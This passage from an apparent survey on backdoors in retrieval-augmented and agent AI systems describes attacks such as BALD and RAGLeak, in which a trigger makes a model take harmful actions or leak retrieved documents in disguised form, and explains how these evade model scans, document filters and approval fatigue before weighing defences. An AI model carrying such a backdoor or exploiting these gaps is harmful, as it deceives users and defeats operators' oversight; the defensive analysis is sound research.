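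In a third version, the trigger brings up one existing document. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the agent received that document in every round, whatever it searched for. The attacker can't change what the document says, but the collection may already contain one that suits his purpose. The Halden agent could train a retriever to return a genuine five-star review whenever a message contains the slogan. Every document in the shop's collection would be genuine, so there would be no reason for a document filter to remove any of them.

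Clean fine-tuning hardly weakened the attack. On HotpotQA, the F1 score on triggered questions was 25.6 before five rounds of fine-tuning and 25.5 afterwards. Xu and colleagues also tested a defence similar to the dummy backdoors of Iwahana and colleagues. They planted a second backdoor and then removed it, but the attacker's backdoor remained. This suggests the defence may not work, though the method they adapted was designed for image models.

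### A model trained to react to a word in a document

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents BALD, an attack on language models that make decisions for cars and household robots. In its retrieval version, the attacker fine-tunes a model to choose a harmful action when a trigger word appears in a retrieved example, then uploads the model for others to use. The attacker also adds a few records to the victim's knowledge base. Each record describes a particular traffic scene and gives sound advice about it, but contains the trigger word. When the car encounters a similar scene, the retriever fetches the record, and the trigger word activates the backdoor.

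Both halves have to be in place:

$$F(\theta', c', q) = p \quad \text{while} \quad F(\theta', c, q) \approx F(\theta, c', q) \approx F(\theta, c, q)$$

The attacker must control the fine-tuning and have some write access to the knowledge base, but only needs to query the retriever. After training, the attacker can pick new scenes by adding records.

In a motorway simulator, the attack succeeded 95.2 to 100% of the time on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The planted record described a very specific scene, down to the make and colour of the car ahead. On nuScenes, a set of real driving scenes, the researchers chose a common roadside object, and the success rate was 35.5% for all three models. The trigger word worked every time the model received the record, so 35.5% is how often the system retrieved the record.

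Poisoned context was much less effective without the altered model. BadChain's demonstrations succeeded in 5.6 to 48.4% of cases on fine-tuned driving models in the same simulator. Against BALD, adding two clean records was enough to make PaLM 2 mostly behave normally, but the attack still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5 with ten clean records.

### A model that leaks the documents it reads

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backdoor that steals documents. The attacker supplies the language model, or an adapter for it, but has no access to the victim's retriever or document collection. After deployment, the attacker sends questions like any other user. When a question contains the trigger, the model outputs the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker can decode.

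The main tests used three models of about 3B parameters, and 40% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. An extraction counted as successful if the recovered text overlapped enough with the retrieved documents. The attack success rate was 91 to 100% on medical conversations, 58 to 73% on company emails and 86 to 88% on code. The code figure overstates the attack's effect, since clean models scored 40 to 44% on the same measure, presumably because a good answer about code often repeats some of the retrieved code.

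A filter that compares each answer with the retrieved documents stopped every attack that copied them openly, but had no effect on RAGLeak. Two other detectors lowered RAGLeak's attack success rate by at most ten points. After clean fine-tuning, RAGLeak still succeeded 89 to 100% of the time on the medical conversations and 54 to 86% on the other two datasets.

### What a check of one part misses

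| Attack | Retriever | Language model | Documents | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRAG | Altered | Clean | Planted and false | To supply the retriever and the collection |
| Xu and colleagues | Altered | Clean | Clean | To supply the retriever and know the collection |
| BALD, retrieval version | Clean | Altered | Planted but accurate | To supply the model and add records |
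| RAGLeak | Clean | Altered | Clean | To supply the model and send questions |

Scanning the language model does not detect TrojanRAG or the attack by Xu and colleagues. A document filter does not detect Xu and colleagues' attack or RAGLeak, and in BALD it could at most flag an odd word in an accurate record. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor also uses both routes when the attacker puts the string on a web page.

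An attack that needs two altered parts does give a careful defender two chances to stop it. If a model scan catches the backdoor with probability $a$ and a document filter catches the planted record with probability $b$, and their failures are independent, the chance of stopping the attack is

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, that is 80%. Against RAGLeak it stays at 60%, because there is no planted document for the filter to catch.

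After an incident, the operator can replay the exact message several times, each time replacing one component with a trusted one. If the harmful output disappears with a different language model, the original model played a part. BALD's harmful output would also disappear if the operator removed the planted record, while RAGLeak's would persist whichever documents the operator removed. Testing the retriever takes longer because a different retriever produces different vectors, so the operator has to encode the whole collection again.

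### Rules on what an agent may do

When the payload is an action, such as sending an email, ordinary software can check the action before carrying it out. The check works the same way wherever the backdoor is. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its job requires. The shop's assistant only has to search for products and look up orders, so it doesn't need a tool for issuing refunds.

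*NetInjectBench* (2026) tested such rules on agents that manage computer networks and read material containing malicious text. The undefended agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. Telling them to be careful reduced this to 25.6%, and having a language model review the decision reduced it to 10%. A fixed set of rules reduced it to zero, and the agents still took a useful action 99.2% of the time. But the test's design largely explains the zero, because the rules relied on authorisation records that the attacker couldn't forge, and the attacks lacked valid authorisation.

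According to *NOMOS* (2026), the Progent system checks every tool call against fixed rules, but uses a language model to write and update those rules for each task. In that paper's comparison, the same model served as the agent and wrote the rules. If that model had a backdoor, the trigger could affect the rules too. *NOMOS* instead turns a written policy into rules beforehand and calls no model while the agent works.

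Rule-based defences seem to help less when one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and another rule-based defence for agents that run shell commands. Neither adaptation measurably improved security across five models, though the researchers limit this finding to their own versions of the defences. This is probably because permission to run shell commands also covers most of the harmful ones.

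Users can also narrow what an agent may do by giving precise instructions. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most decisions to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

Least privilege also applies to what a system can read. Tran and colleagues describe a case in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed text from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. If a system retrieves only documents that the current user is allowed to open, an attacker using RAGLeak can steal only what their own account could read. That would protect a company from outsiders, but it wouldn't stop users of a shared collection from stealing its contents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover the full range of access controls.

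### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a stricter design from 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information the plan requires. An ordinary program carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from. If a web page contains an instruction to forward all invoices, that instruction never reaches the model that writes the plan.

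*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out injected instructions. The table also includes results from *NetInjectBench* and *AutoDojo*'s results for a filter called PIGuard. "Useful work" means success on the user's task, measured under attack in every case except PIGuard's.

| Defence | Agent's model | ASR before and after | Useful work before and after |
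|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-4o mini | 45% to 5% | 70% to 32.5% |
| CaMeL | Llama | 25% to 2.5% | 35% to 25% |
| PromptArmor | GPT-4o mini | 45% to 12.5% | 70% to 75% |
| PromptArmor | Llama | 25% to 5% | 35% to 35% |
| Fixed rules | Three models | 82.5% to 0% | 16.7% to 99.2% |
| PIGuard | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Under 10% to 0% | 89.5% to 54.4% |

CaMeL stopped the most attacks on both models but cut GPT-4o mini's useful work by more than half. The percentages for CaMeL and PromptArmor are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with as few as 40 test cases, so small differences mean little. The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 8.2% when *AutoDojo* generated new attacks against it, and the filter had already reduced useful work by 35 points.

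*Twin Agent* (2026) tries to sacrifice less of the agent's usefulness. One agent explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to another, which holds the permissions. Limiting the hints more tightly improves security but reduces how much useful work gets done. The researchers report that the design keeps much of the original agent's ability, but they offer no formal guarantee.

All these tests used prompt injection, not backdoors, and separation protects against only some backdoors. It should keep a poisoned web page, or a trigger word on one, away from the planning model. But when the trigger is in the user's own request, like Hu and colleagues' file path, the planning model has to read it. If that model's weights contain the backdoor, its plan will be malicious, and the program will carry it out as a trusted instruction. Fixed rules on actions would still apply to that plan.

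### Isolation and human approval

Isolated execution limits the damage from actions that the rules allow. The agent runs its commands in a separate environment with a copy of the files it needs, no stored passwords and access to only a few network addresses. In this environment, the command that Hu and colleagues planted couldn't download its script, and the one in *SilentCall* would have no credentials to upload. But legitimate work often needs the network too. If the operator allows access to a public code-hosting site so that the agent can install software, the attacker can put the script on the same site.

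The software can stop and ask a person before the agent takes an action that is too useful to forbid but too risky to leave to the agent, such as paying a new supplier. It should show the person the exact action, taken from the tool call, because a backdoored model could describe it misleadingly.

Approval works best when requests are rare. Suppose an agent requests approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user will approve harmless requests for about 200 days, on average, before the harmful one appears, and may have stopped reading them by then. A command that downloads and runs a script also looks like an ordinary software installation. The results in the table come from automatic defences, so they don't measure how often a busy person would approve such a command.

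### Records of origin

A digital signature on a model file shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature would expose someone who swaps the file on a download site, but not the attacker in TrojanRAG, BALD or RAGLeak, who publishes the file and can sign it.

The publisher of a dataset that lists web addresses can store a hash of each page, a short fingerprint calculated from its content. If an attacker buys an expired domain and changes the page, the hash no longer matches and the developer can leave the page out. Pages with legitimate updates also fail this check, so the dataset slowly shrinks. The check also gives no protection if the page was poisoned before the publisher calculated the hash, as with a malicious edit in a Wikipedia snapshot.

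Operators can make their records more useful by logging, for each answer, the versions of the language model, its adapters and the retriever, along with the retrieved documents and the accounts that submitted them. When somebody discovers a backdoored retriever, operators with such a log can find out whether they used that version and which answers it affected. The replay test also depends on these records, because an operator who has since updated the retriever may not be able to reproduce the fault without them.

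### Answers that people believe

Rules on actions can't block an attack whose payload is an answer. *CapLite* (2026) uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, banking and travel tasks with 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Its ASR covers only the 929 in which the attacker needs a tool call, and excludes the 20 in which the attacker only wants a certain sentence in the final answer. That exclusion makes sense for a defence that controls tools, but we could learn little about the Halden scheme even from a perfect score.

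RAGLeak also gets past these rules, because it sends the stolen documents out through an ordinary answer. BALD's payload is an action, such as a lane change, that a rule can't ban outright because a car has to be able to change lanes. A rule could distinguish safe lane changes from dangerous ones only if it used sensor data that didn't pass through the language model.

Isolation and approval don't help the shop's customer either. If he believes the recommendation, he will order the Halden kettle himself and confirm the purchase when the shop asks.
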